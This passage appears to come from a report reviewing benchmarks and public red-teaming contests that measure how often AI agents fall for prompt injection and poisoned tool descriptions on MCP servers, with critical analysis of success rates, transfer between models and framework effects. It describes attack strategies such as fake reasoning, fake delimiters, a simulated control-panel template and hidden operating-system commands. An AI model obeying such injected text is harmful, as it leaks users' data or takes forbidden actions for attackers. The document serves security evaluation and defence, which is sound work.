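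If the attacker runs the server, a model's highest attack success rate matters more than its average, but if the attacker has to go through an honest relay, only retrieval injection matters. Retrieval injection worked 40% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 30% of the time on GPT-5, even though the two hostile-result attacks hardly ever worked on GPT-5. However, all the retrieval injection rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 cases per model, so the gap between these two models would be about two cases.

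The out-of-scope parameter attack has the highest average success rate of any type, 76.5%, and even Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most resistant model, supplied the parameter in 36.25% of cases. But the hostile tool only ever requests the model's name. The result is evidence that models readily fill in a parameter a tool doesn't need, but not that they would do the same for a password.

Combined attacks do not always work better than their parts, although Zhang and colleagues describe the parts as reinforcing each other. Adding a false error to a poisoned description raised the success rate on GPT-4o-mini to 95.4%, well above either attack alone, but it made almost no difference on GPT-5. On Qwen3 8B, the combination succeeded in 22.1% of cases, against 66.6% for the false error alone. Combinations with a lure often do worse because the model must choose the hostile tool over an honest one before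 the second attack can begin. For example, the false error averaged 39.2% alone and 14.6% with name collision.

GPT-5 seems to choose hostile tools quite readily but then disregard what they return. When a tool with a boastful description requested the model's name, the attack succeeded in 86.3% of cases, so GPT-5 must have picked that tool at least that often. When a tool with the same boast returned a false error, the attack succeeded in 1.3% of cases.

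### How the average is put together

The average over the twelve attack types weights each type equally, so retrieval injection, with roughly 20 cases, counts as much as prompt injection, with about 300. Three of the types measure only whether the model reveals its name, which does little harm, yet they make up a quarter of the average.

GPT-5 appears more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash when all attack types are averaged, but less vulnerable when the three types that ask for the model's name are left out. Without them, GPT-5's average falls from 37.2% to 20.7%, while Gemini's falls only from 30.3% to 28.7%. Which average is more useful depends on the attacks a company is concerned about. A company that worries about altered files would leave those types out, whereas one that expects hostile tools to ask for customer data might keep them, treating the model's name as a stand-in for that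 data.

### Task performance under attack

Because a model can look secure simply by using tools badly, Zhang and colleagues also measure *performance under attack* (PUA), the share of user tasks that a model completes while an attack is in progress. They combine it with the attack success rate (ASR) in a measure called *net resilient performance* (NRP):

NRP = PUA × (1 − ASR)

GPT-5 had the highest NRP of the ten models, 53.0%. It completed 84.3% of tasks and had an ASR of 37.2%, so its NRP is 0.843 × 0.628. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest ASR, 19.7%, but its NRP was 27.4% because it completed only 34.1% of tasks.

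Retrieval injection never succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen3 8B, but these models also completed none of the tasks. A task counts as complete when the model has called the required tools, and here the planted instructions were in a file that the model had to read. The three models probably never opened the file, in which case their 0% attack success rate is not evidence of resistance. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed every task and followed the planted instructions in 75% of cases.

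NRP also has weaknesses. The completion rate may be too high, because calling the right tool does not guarantee a correct answer. In four of the twelve attack types, the hostile tool never returns real data and the user's task is impossible, so Zhang and colleagues leave these types out of the PUA but keep them in the ASR. The formula also fixes the trade-off between usefulness and safety, though a hospital and a hobbyist would weigh the two differently. A model that completes half its tasks and resists every attack gets the same score as one that completes every task and falls for half the attacks.

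### Attacks on the server, the host and the user

Zong and colleagues used longer tasks, in which a model may take up to 20 steps and work with several servers. They took tasks from an existing benchmark and paired each with one attack. One program checks whether the model completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. In one case, the user asks about holdings in a company, and a poisoned tool description replaces its stock symbol with that of another company. The model plans correctly but looks up the wrong company.

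The 20 attack types fall into three groups. The server group has 183 of the 245 cases and includes poisoned descriptions, look-alike tool names, hostile results and trusted tools that are later redefined. The host group has 30 cases, in which the attacker changes messages inside the host, for example by rewriting the user's request or replaying an old one. The user group has 32 cases, mostly harmful requests, such as one to extract passwords through a file-reading tool.

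Qwen3-235B had the lowest overall rate, 29.8%, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet at 31.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 33.1%. GPT-5 and Kimi K2 each had 37.6%. Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 were between 40% and 43%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 45.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 46.9% and o4-mini 48.2%.

These totals include attacks that a model may have had no chance to resist. If an attacker has rewritten the user's request inside the host, the model sees only the new version and may have nothing to compare it with. Host attacks succeeded 81.9% of the time on average, compared with 33.5% for server attacks and 39.4% for user attacks. Without the host attacks, the overall rates would range from 23.3% to 42.8%. Zong and colleagues report that one host attack, identity spoofing, succeeded against all 13 models, and call this a universal vulnerability. But the published rates for the other three host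 attacks are consistent with 8, 12 and 9 test cases, which leaves only one for identity spoofing.

A single attack type can determine a model's rank. The largest type, command injection, hides an operating system command in a tool description. It succeeded in 26 of 31 cases against o4-mini and in 1 of 31 against Claude 4 Sonnet. Without this type, o4-mini's attack success rate drops from the highest of the 13 models to the seventh highest. GPT-4.1 has nearly the opposite profile. It fell for 12.9% of the command injections but chose the look-alike tool in 78.3% of cases, twice as often as o4-mini.

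Zong and colleagues describe ten of the 13 models as "spiky", meaning that their rates vary widely between attack types. Their measure gives every type equal weight, including two that have only one case each and so can only score 0% or 100%. The label therefore overstates the variation. The evidence for the contrast in command injection is much stronger.

Vulnerability profiles can also shift when a developer adds a defence. When Zong and colleagues put a safety warning in front of the user's request, the overall attack success rate fell by only 1.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the rate fell by 21.5 points for attacks that asked for harmful code to run and rose by 9.4 points for look-alike tools. The warning lowered the attack success rate against o4-mini by 9.0 points and raised it against Kimi K2 by 5.3 points.

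### How much the server matters

If success rates varied greatly between servers, a model's score would depend heavily on which servers the testers picked. Wang and colleagues don't report rates by server, although their dataset records the server for each case. Even those rates would reflect only the servers' tool lists and the accompanying user tasks, because MCPTox scores the calls a model writes, not what the server does with them.

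The closest evidence comes from MCP-SafetyBench, which reports attack success rates for five areas of work, each with its own servers. Averaged over the models, attacks succeeded in 46.6% of financial analysis cases and 30.3% of web search cases. Zong and colleagues suggest that financial tasks involve more tool calls, which give an attack more openings, and that web search offers an attacker fewer useful actions. The ranking of the models also varies by area. Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5 than against GPT-4o in location and navigation tasks (34.0% vs. 50.9%), but more often in web search (37.7% vs. 13.2%).

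These results don't isolate the effect of the server, because the areas also differ in their user tasks and attacks. The mix of attacks can't be the same in every area, since some types have only one or two cases in the whole suite. A cleaner test would run the same attacks and tasks with different servers.

Zong and colleagues varied the number of servers for GPT-4.1 in financial analysis. The success rate rose from 43.4% with two servers to 47.2% with four, a difference of two cases out of 53. This increase is too small to support a conclusion, especially since the same model had a rate of 54.7% in this area in the main experiment.

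### Results on newer models

By October 2026, newer versions had replaced most of the models in these suites. The 2025 results are still good evidence that models are vulnerable to different attacks, but they are a poor guide to choosing a model now.

*MCP-ITP* (2026) reran part of MCPTox in January 2026, using the 548 cases of implicit function hijacking on 12 agents as a baseline for automatically generated attacks. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which concerns a scheme by which web pages offer tools to an agent, tested identical attacks on older and newer models. Attacks that needed only the presence of a malicious tool succeeded almost every time on both generations. Attacks that relied on the wording of the tool's description gave mixed results. The success rate of one fell from 75% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 38% on Claude Opus 4.6, but rose from 72% on GPT-4o to 78% on GPT-5.4.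 The rate for another fell between the two GPT models and rose from 30% to 50% between the two Claude models. A newer model may thus be weaker against a particular attack even if it is stronger on average.

Besides the July 2026 run by Shaikh and Montaruli, the main fixed suite on recent models is *COPEX*. Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) ran 125 scenarios three times on each of nine models, keeping the surrounding software the same. The attack success rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.7, at 44.3%. It was 45.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 67.5% for GPT-5.5, 74.1% for Gemini 3.1 and highest for Grok 4.3, at 81.6%.

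COPEX groups its 25 attack types by whether the attacker gets in through the user's task and accompanying content, the client, the server and its tools, or the network connection. Server and tool attacks succeeded about equally often against GPT-5.5 (61.8%) and Gemini 3.1 (64.8%). Attacks through the task succeeded less often against Gemini (61.7%) than against GPT-5.5 (75.0%), but attacks through the client succeeded much more often against Gemini (95.2%) than against GPT-5.5 (66.7%). GPT-5.5's lower overall average is due entirely to the client attacks.

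Some attacks on the client and the connection succeed partly through steps that are not shown to the model. One such attack redirects the client to a different server address, and it worked against every model. Birhan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting separate rates for each entry point and each attack type. The 62.5% average for server and tool attacks also depends partly on factors other than the models, because that group includes servers whose own code is malicious. In one example, a malicious server reports success to the model while it opens a remote connection for the attacker.

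## Public competitions, and whether an attack on one model works on another

A fixed test suite contains only the attacks that its designers wrote or collected. In a public competition, hundreds of people compete for prize money by inventing new attacks, watching how each model responds and trying again. Gray Swan AI has hosted two large competitions against AI agents, one in spring 2025 and one whose results it published in March 2026. Both produced thousands of successful attack texts, which the organisers replayed on other models to see whether they worked there too.

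### The Agent Red Teaming challenge

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a competition in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios for a share of $171,800 in prize money. Each model acted as an agent with simulated tools and a set of rules. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk that was allowed to open only the current patient's record, and participants had to obtain another patient's. In some scenarios, participants typed their attacks to the agent directly. In others, they hid instructions in data that the agent's tools returned, such as a log entry that led the agent to give every user access to all the system's files. Only the hidden instructions resemble an attack through a tool server, but the published ranking of models combines the results of both kinds of attack.

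Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which some 62,000 (3.5%) succeeded. According to Gray Swan's (2025) counts, the most resistant model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on, against which 1.47% of attempts succeeded. The rate was 1.61% for the same model without reasoning, 1.85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.41% for GPT-4o. The least resistant models were Llama 3.1 405B (5.89%), Pixtral Large (6.23%) and Llama 3.3 70B (6.49%). Seven models, all in the middle of the table, remain anonymous at their developers' request.

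Despite these low rates, participants broke every model in every scenario. The top five participants each had 924 "unique breaks". If a unique break means one scenario on one model, each of them probably broke all 44 scenarios on 21 of the 22 models, since 44 × 21 = 924.

The average success rates for direct and indirect attacks, 5.7% and 27.1%, come from a separate tally in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. The tally's overall average of 12.7% is higher than the rate for the most vulnerable model in Gray Swan's table, so it must use a different denominator or weighting. It is still useful for comparing types of harm. The gap between direct and indirect attacks was widest for forbidden actions, where indirect attacks, which come through outside data, succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct attacks 4.2%.

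### From a few percent to nearly 100%

The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark, with up to five for each pair of model and scenario. The maximum for 22 models would have been 4,840, so nearly every pair had the full five. When they replayed these attacks on 19 models, most of the models failed in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 tries.

The benchmark rate is higher because the benchmark selects texts and counts successes differently, not because the models had become weaker since the contest. It keeps only texts that have already worked on some model, while the contest rate also includes every text that failed. It reports the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, rather than the share of attempts that succeed.

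The counting alone makes a large difference. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With the contest's average of 3.5%, this gives 30% after 10 attempts and 97% after 100.

A model that resists one attack text in a scenario is more likely to resist the next one there, so real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for that model on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others, so the rate for a single attempt is not enough to predict how often a persistent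 attacker will succeed.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

In the Arena, every attack arrived through content that the agent read, so its results apply more directly to tool servers. Participants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2 with thinking.

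The gap between the best and worst models looks much smaller when measured by the share of scenarios broken at least once. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. They also broke DeepSeek V3.1 in all 29 of its scenarios, which were fewer because it cannot process images. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus by success per attempt, but less than 3 times by scenarios broken. The second measure cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot show differences between models that participants broke in every scenario.

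Breaks accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the three weeks. Dziemian takes this as evidence that more effort would always have produced more breaks. That is likely for the weaker models, but participants can also produce a steady rate by reusing one working trick across scenarios, so the rate does not prove that they kept finding new attacks.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published its own account, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. It stresses that participants broke every model, but some far more often than others. It concludes that such comparisons can help users choose a model for work with agents. CAISI helped design the analysis and used the same data, so its account is not an independent check of the results.

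Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition and advised on its design. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, so they could not have gone easier on Claude because of its name, but the choice of scenarios could still have been biased.

### Results for tool use, coding and computer use

Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts in tool-use scenarios, 3.13% in computer-use scenarios, where the agent operates a graphical interface, and 2.51% in coding scenarios. Most models were most vulnerable in tool use, but attacks succeeded more often in computer use against Opus 4.5 (1.1%, versus 0.6% in tool use) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2%, versus 8.9%). Gemini would still have ranked last without the computer-use scenarios, but by a much smaller margin.

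The order of the three settings may not hold elsewhere. The organisers built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real coding agents, and suggest that these looked more like the models' safety training than the invented conversations in the other settings did. Computer use had only 8 scenarios, compared with 18 for tool use. Its average also leaves out three models that cannot process images, including two of the weaker models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1.

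The tool-use rate is the relevant one for choosing a model to use with tool servers. By that measure, Gemini was about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus.

### Which strategies worked on which models

The organisers used language models to label the strategies in each attack, then reduced the labels to 27. Fake reasoning worked most often, in 4.3% of attempts. In this strategy, the attacker inserts text that looks like the model's own thoughts, ending in a decision to comply. Telling the model not to think critically worked in 4.1% of attempts, and promising rewards or threatening punishment in 4.0%. Emotional appeals worked least often, in 1.6%.

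Most strategies had rates between 3% and 4.3%, so the ranking means little. A typical attempt also combined about four strategies, so each strategy's rate partly reflects the others.

The organisers compared three groups of models: Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and four models with openly available weights. Fake reasoning was among the most successful strategies against all three. Claude and GPT were also vulnerable to fake delimiters, which imitate the markers that separate a tool's output from the user's messages. The open-weight models were more vulnerable to strategies that ranked lower overall.

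This last difference may come from the scenarios rather than the models. The most successful strategies varied between tool use, coding and computer use, and three of the four open-weight models had no computer-use scenarios. The prominence of fake reasoning may also be temporary, because the Arena disabled thinking for most models. A model that writes its own reasoning may be easier or harder to fool with fake reasoning.

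Some of these strategies had already worked a year earlier, in the 2025 challenge. Participants used fake system instructions to break every model in every scenario. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also gives examples in which fake reasoning and messages claiming that a new session had begun worked against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models in that contest.

### How to read a transfer matrix

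A *transfer matrix* shows how often attacks that work on one model also work on another, for every pair of models in a test. Each row is a *source* model, on which the attacks first succeeded, and each column is a *target* model, on which testers replay them. Each cell gives the *transfer rate*, the share of the source's successful attacks that also succeed on the target.

Suppose a tester runs the same 1,000 attack texts on three models, A, B and C. Ten texts succeed against A, 40 against B and 100 against C. Six succeed against both A and B, eight against both A and C, and 24 against both B and C.

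| Attacks that broke | Also broke A | Also broke B | Also broke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 texts) | – | 60% | 80% |
| B (40 texts) | 15% | – | 60% |
| C (100 texts) | 8% | 24% | – |

Attacks that broke the strongest model usually work on the others (top row), but attacks that broke the weakest seldom work on the strongest (bottom row). The blank diagonal cells would show how often an attack works again on the model it first broke. In practice this rate is well below 100%, because a model's responses vary.

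The matrix is asymmetric even though the overlap between any two models is the same in both directions. The eight texts that break both A and C are 80% of the ten that break A and 8% of the hundred that break C. Any two models with very different attack success rates will produce this asymmetry if they share some weaknesses.

Comparing the transfer rate with the target's ordinary rate shows how much two models' weaknesses overlap. A random text breaks C 10% of the time, but a text that broke A breaks C 80% of the time. The rate for A also rises eightfold, from 1% for a random text to 8% for one that broke C. If A and C had no weakness in common, the transfer rate would equal the ordinary rate in both directions.

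### The 2,679 replayed attacks

After the Arena, the organisers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario. They replayed these 2,679 attacks on all 13 models and on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 (without thinking). Models that cannot process images received 2,449 of the attacks.

| Attacks that broke | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
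| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 texts) | – | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (150 texts) | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 (454 texts) | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (276 texts) | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

In the 2025 challenge, attacks on the more resistant models had also transferred best. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk by Zou, one of that contest's researchers, reports that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer to other models.

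Dziemian concludes that an attacker who can break the most robust model can probably break the others too, while simple attacks that work on weak models do not carry over to stronger ones. The organisers' explanation is that an attack can get past strong safety training only by exploiting a fundamental flaw in how models follow instructions, and other models share that flaw.

The asymmetry alone is weak support for this explanation, as the invented example shows. Attacks in the contest succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini as against Opus. If both models had received the same texts, a transfer rate of 44% to 81% from Opus to Gemini would mean a rate of only about 3% to 5% in the other direction, even if the attacks did not differ in kind.

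Comparing two sets of attacks on the same target is more informative, because the target's vulnerability is then the same for both. At least 44% of the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 also broke Sonnet 4.5, compared with 1% of those that broke Qwen3 VL. The attacks that broke Opus may have been better in general, or they may have exploited a weakness that the two Claude models share.

### Attack templates that work on many models

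Some attacks differ only in a sentence or a few words. To find them, the organisers converted the text of each successful attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning and linked texts whose numbers were very similar. They kept the five groups that covered at least three scenarios.

The largest group contains 63 texts, which together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The texts present the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, so that the attacker's instructions seem to come from whoever runs the system. The other four groups each cover three to eight scenarios.

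The 63 texts in the group span 21 scenarios and nine models, but each text was a success against one model in one scenario, so together they cover at most a third of the 189 possible combinations. The template is versatile, but nobody has shown that it breaks all nine models in all 21 scenarios.

The 2025 challenge measured more directly how well attacks transfer between models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an attack template in which only the harmful request changes. The template caused violations in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B and on Cohere's Command-R. An attacker could have reused it instead of writing a new attack for each agent.

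### Shared weaknesses and separate ones

Each model shares some of its weaknesses with other models. Attacks that broke Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, although few of those models come from the same developer. Models in the same family seem to share more weaknesses. In 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were vulnerable to similar attacks, as were GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

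Another part is specific to the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate in the contest by a wide margin, yet only 45% of the replayed attacks worked on it, fewer than on Qwen3 VL (53%) or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). Participants may have found something that worked particularly well on Gemini 2.5 Pro and used it repeatedly. This would raise the contest rate but affect the replay less, because the replay takes at most nine attacks from any pair of model and scenario. Only 16% of the replayed attacks worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model lacked many of the weaknesses that Gemini 2.5 Pro shared with other models.

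This matters for a company that hopes to use a second model as a safeguard. Suppose it uses models A and C from the invented example and allows an action only if both propose it. C resists 90% of all the texts but only two of the ten that get past A. The other eight, 0.8% of all the texts, therefore get past both models, whereas multiplying the two attack success rates would give 0.1%.

### Uneven effort, reused texts and selected attacks

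The participants chose which models to attack and how, so the contest itself could have produced some of these patterns.

**Uneven effort.** Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and Opus 4.5 about 12,000, but the difference in attack success per attempt is far too large for this to explain. The weaker models also did not attract more participants, and the order of the models changed little during the competition. The count of broken scenarios depends more on the number of attempts, and Opus would probably have failed in more than 13 scenarios if it had received as many attempts as Gemini. The 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of all activity, so the results largely reflect their habits.

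The timing of attempts can matter too. The organisers of the 2025 challenge added OpenAI's o3 towards the end, when participants already had texts that worked on other models. They warn that this may have inflated o3's rate of 2.50%. That rate is based on 13,958 attempts, while most models had more than 70,000.

A participant who has broken one model can try the same text on the next. In 2025, participants had a prize incentive to do this, because the main ranking counted unique breaks. This reuse means that the contest rates of different models are not independent. In the Arena, the number of breaks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants discovered the widely applicable templates. In four of the five template groups, including the largest, a single participant wrote all the texts.

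Reuse also makes "source model" ambiguous in the transfer matrix. An attack counted under Opus 4.5 succeeded there, but its author may have developed it on Grok 4 and tried it on Opus last. Texts that participants had already reused across several models are bound to transfer well. This doesn't affect the replay itself, since every text went to every model that could process it, but the sample may contain more widely applicable attacks than if each participant had worked on a single model.

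The replay includes only attacks that had already succeeded on at least one model, so the 53% transfer rate on Qwen3 VL does not estimate how often a new attack would work on it. Of these attacks, 70% came from successes against seven of the more vulnerable models. Opus 4.5's overall rate of 2.5% would have been higher if a larger share had come from successes against resistant models.

A more serious problem for the claim that attacks on strong models are better attacks is that the two sets of attacks come from different scenarios. The 44 texts that broke Opus came from at most 13 scenarios, which may be the ones where every model is easiest to break. The attacks on Gemini came from all 37, including the 24 where Opus never failed. Some of the asymmetry could therefore reflect the difficulty of the scenarios rather than the strength of the texts. A fairer comparison would use only attacks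 from the scenarios where Opus failed.

The sample is also small. With 44 attacks, a measured rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and more if several texts share an author or a template. The results are good evidence that many attacks on Opus work on other models, but they aren't enough to rank those models by how many of these attacks work on each.

Automated attackers can introduce a similar bias. Gray Swan's program Shade uses models trained partly on techniques from Gray Swan's competitions. The AI company Reflection commissioned a test of its model Beam with Shade, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that the attacker for indirect prompt injection was trained against Claude models. Such an attacker may do best against the models it was trained against, or it may have learned strong attacks that work on all models. Either would distort a comparison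 between developers.

### Later rounds

Gray Swan planned to repeat the Arena every quarter with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026.

Recent Claude models resisted the benchmark from the 2025 challenge almost completely, and a newer one has replaced it. The technology site TechFeed describes the newer benchmark as a joint project of Anthropic, Gray Swan, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, with 1,130 widely applicable attacks in 28 scenarios. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the newer benchmark's results for an attacker with 15 attempts.

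| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had previously reported the best result so far for Mythos 5.

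The differences are large, and the Claude models do best here, as they did in both competitions. But Anthropic helped build the benchmark and published these figures. Developers also receive the competition attacks that worked on their own models so they can train against them, although the organisers hold back some data for testing. The benchmark uses attacks that work on many models, so it mainly tests shared weaknesses. A model could do well on it and still have a weakness of its own that only a new search for attacks would find.

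A new three-week contest may fill part of this gap. It offers prizes for indirect prompt injections against agents as companies deploy them, so its results will reflect the whole product, including any filters, rather than the model alone.

An attacker with one fixed target may fare much worse than the Arena's participants did. Willison (2026) reports on an informal contest in which about 2,000 people tried to extract a secret by emailing an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. All 6,000 attempts failed. At the Arena's success rate for Opus 4.5, about 30 would have worked. However, the assistant's instructions forbade it to reveal secrets or follow commands because of an email, and the contest had only one goal. Even the Arena's participants, who had many goals to choose from, never broke Opus 4.5 in 24 of the Arena's 37 scenarios.

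## Separating the model's part from that of the agent framework

Whether an attack succeeds depends on the model, the agent framework and the connected servers together. To find out what one of them contributes, a tester changes it, keeps the rest fixed and checks whether the outcome changes. For example, if model A leaks a file and model B does not, with the same framework, attack text, tools and user request, the difference comes from the models. The same method works for the framework and the servers.

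A single swap can mislead, however, because its result may depend on what the tester held fixed. These invented success rates are for two models in two frameworks:

| | Framework X | Framework Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Model B | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Average | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Framework Y would be much more dangerous than X for a company that uses model A, but much less dangerous than X for a company that uses model B. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of changing one component depends on the other. A tester who looked only at the averages would conclude that neither the model nor the framework matters.

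In a less extreme interaction, model A in framework Y might have a rate of 40% while the other three combinations have 10%. The company could then lower the rate to 10% by replacing either component, so it would be arbitrary to blame only the model or only the framework.

### 18 models under the same conditions

Shaikh and Montaruli applied the test on a large scale when they ran mcpvenom in July 2026. Their 12 "frameworks" are eleven agent frameworks and, as a baseline, OpenAI's programming interface with no framework around it. They ran the same 45 scenarios in each, with identical system prompts and the same two servers. This gave the following success rates by model:

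| Model | Success rate | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% | GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Llama 4 Scout | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% | Qwen3-Next-80B | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% | Ministral 3 14B | 34.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1% | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% | Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
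| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% | Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% | Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

With everything else held constant, changing the model shifted the rate by up to 49 percentage points. The reason for a low rate is less clear. Claude Opus 4.8 often recognised the attack, and explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused in this way in only 17 of its 453 resistant cells. In the others it may have ignored the instruction, overlooked it or not got far enough with the task to act on it. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well the models perform these tasks without an attack, so the low rates of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 27B could partly reflect limited skill with tools.

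### Results by attack class

The study sorts its scenarios into 14 classes, with these results across all models and frameworks:

| Attack class | Successes / verdicts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter binding | 108 / 208 | 51.9% |
| Tool poisoning | 1,460 / 5,359 | 27.2% |
| Confused deputy | 161 / 627 | 25.7% |
| Annotation injection | 50 / 206 | 24.3% |
| Long-context dilution | 50 / 207 | 24.2% |
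| Streaming injection | 47 / 209 | 22.5% |
| Cross-phase persistence | 38 / 209 | 18.2% |
| Semantic shadowing | 29 / 208 | 13.9% |
| Cross-agent injection | 16 / 120 | 13.3% |
| Memory poisoning | 118 / 1,025 | 11.5% |
| Notification injection | 21 / 209 | 10.0% |
| Dynamic registration | 8 / 209 | 3.8% |
| Authority spoofing | 7 / 210 | 3.3% |
| Unicode encoding | 0 / 209 | 0.0% |

One scenario can produce at most 216 verdicts (18 models × 12 frameworks), so 11 of the 14 classes must consist of a single scenario. The 51.9% for parameter binding, which targets a call's arguments, is therefore based on only one attack text.

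Some of the scenarios are also named after mechanisms that they don't test. In the streaming, notifications, dynamic registration and semantic shadowing scenarios, the tool description only mentions the mechanism, and the test never uses it. The 3.8% for dynamic registration is therefore not evidence that models resist tools that a server adds mid-session.

The most successful kind of poisoned description was written in Chinese or German and presented the theft as a compliance requirement. It worked 66.0% of the time. Shaikh and Montaruli infer that models' safety training is weaker outside English, but the published rates don't separate the effect of the language from that of the compliance framing.

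### Nine similar frameworks and three outliers

Nine of the 12 frameworks had nearly the same overall rate: Haystack and Google ADK (both 23.4%), Semantic Kernel (23.7%), LlamaIndex (24.1%), LangChain (24.2%), DSPy (25.2%), the OpenAI interface without a framework (25.3%), Agno (25.6%) and CrewAI (26.1%). These small differences may not come from the frameworks, because DSPy, Agno and CrewAI could not run GPT-5.5, and leaving out a fairly resistant model raises the average.

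The bare interface falls in the middle of the group, so adding a framework made little difference on average. This fits Shaikh and Montaruli's finding from the code that all eleven frameworks pass a tool's description to the model without checking it.

The remaining three frameworks differ for mechanical reasons.

**Pydantic AI (16.6%)** refuses to start when two servers offer tools with the same name. The hostile server copies a legitimate tool's name in 14 of the 45 scenarios, so 250 cells count as resistant although no model was involved. Without those cells, Pydantic AI's rate is 123 out of 492, or 25.0%, about the same as for the other nine. An attacker can avoid the check by choosing a different name, and the check would also stop a user from connecting two legitimate servers that each offer a tool called `search`.

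**AG2 (4.6%)** rarely completes the outgoing call that the attacker wants. Only 37 of its 810 cells were vulnerable. In 24 of them the agent read a planted file, and in 13 it sent a call with the attacker's address but no request arrived. At the average rate of the nine similar frameworks, about 200 cells would have been vulnerable. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, the models still wrote the malicious calls, so AG2 would lose this protection if its developers changed how it executes them. It is also unclear whether AG2 completes legitimate outgoing calls more reliably. If it doesn't, whatever keeps its attack rate low also makes the assistant fail often.

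**smolagents (34.4%)** presents tools as Python objects with explanatory text, and the model writes code that uses them, whereas in most frameworks the model fills in a structured request. Parameter binding succeeded against 13 of the 17 models tested in smolagents, and confused-deputy attacks succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 25.7% overall. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that models learned to be careful with structured tool definitions and that this caution doesn't carry over to code. They also note that smolagents does little to validate calls. A tester would have to change only the format in which smolagents presents its tools to separate these explanations.

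### Does all the resistance lie in the model?

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that all the resistance they observed is "model-level". This is well supported in the sense that no framework tries to detect poisoned descriptions, but frameworks do sometimes prevent attacks. Pydantic AI stopped 250 attacks by itself and AG2 roughly 160, together about 6% of the 7,102 resistant verdicts. In one further scenario, the model provider's interface rejected characters in the hostile tool's name in seven frameworks, and AG2 rejected them in its own check.

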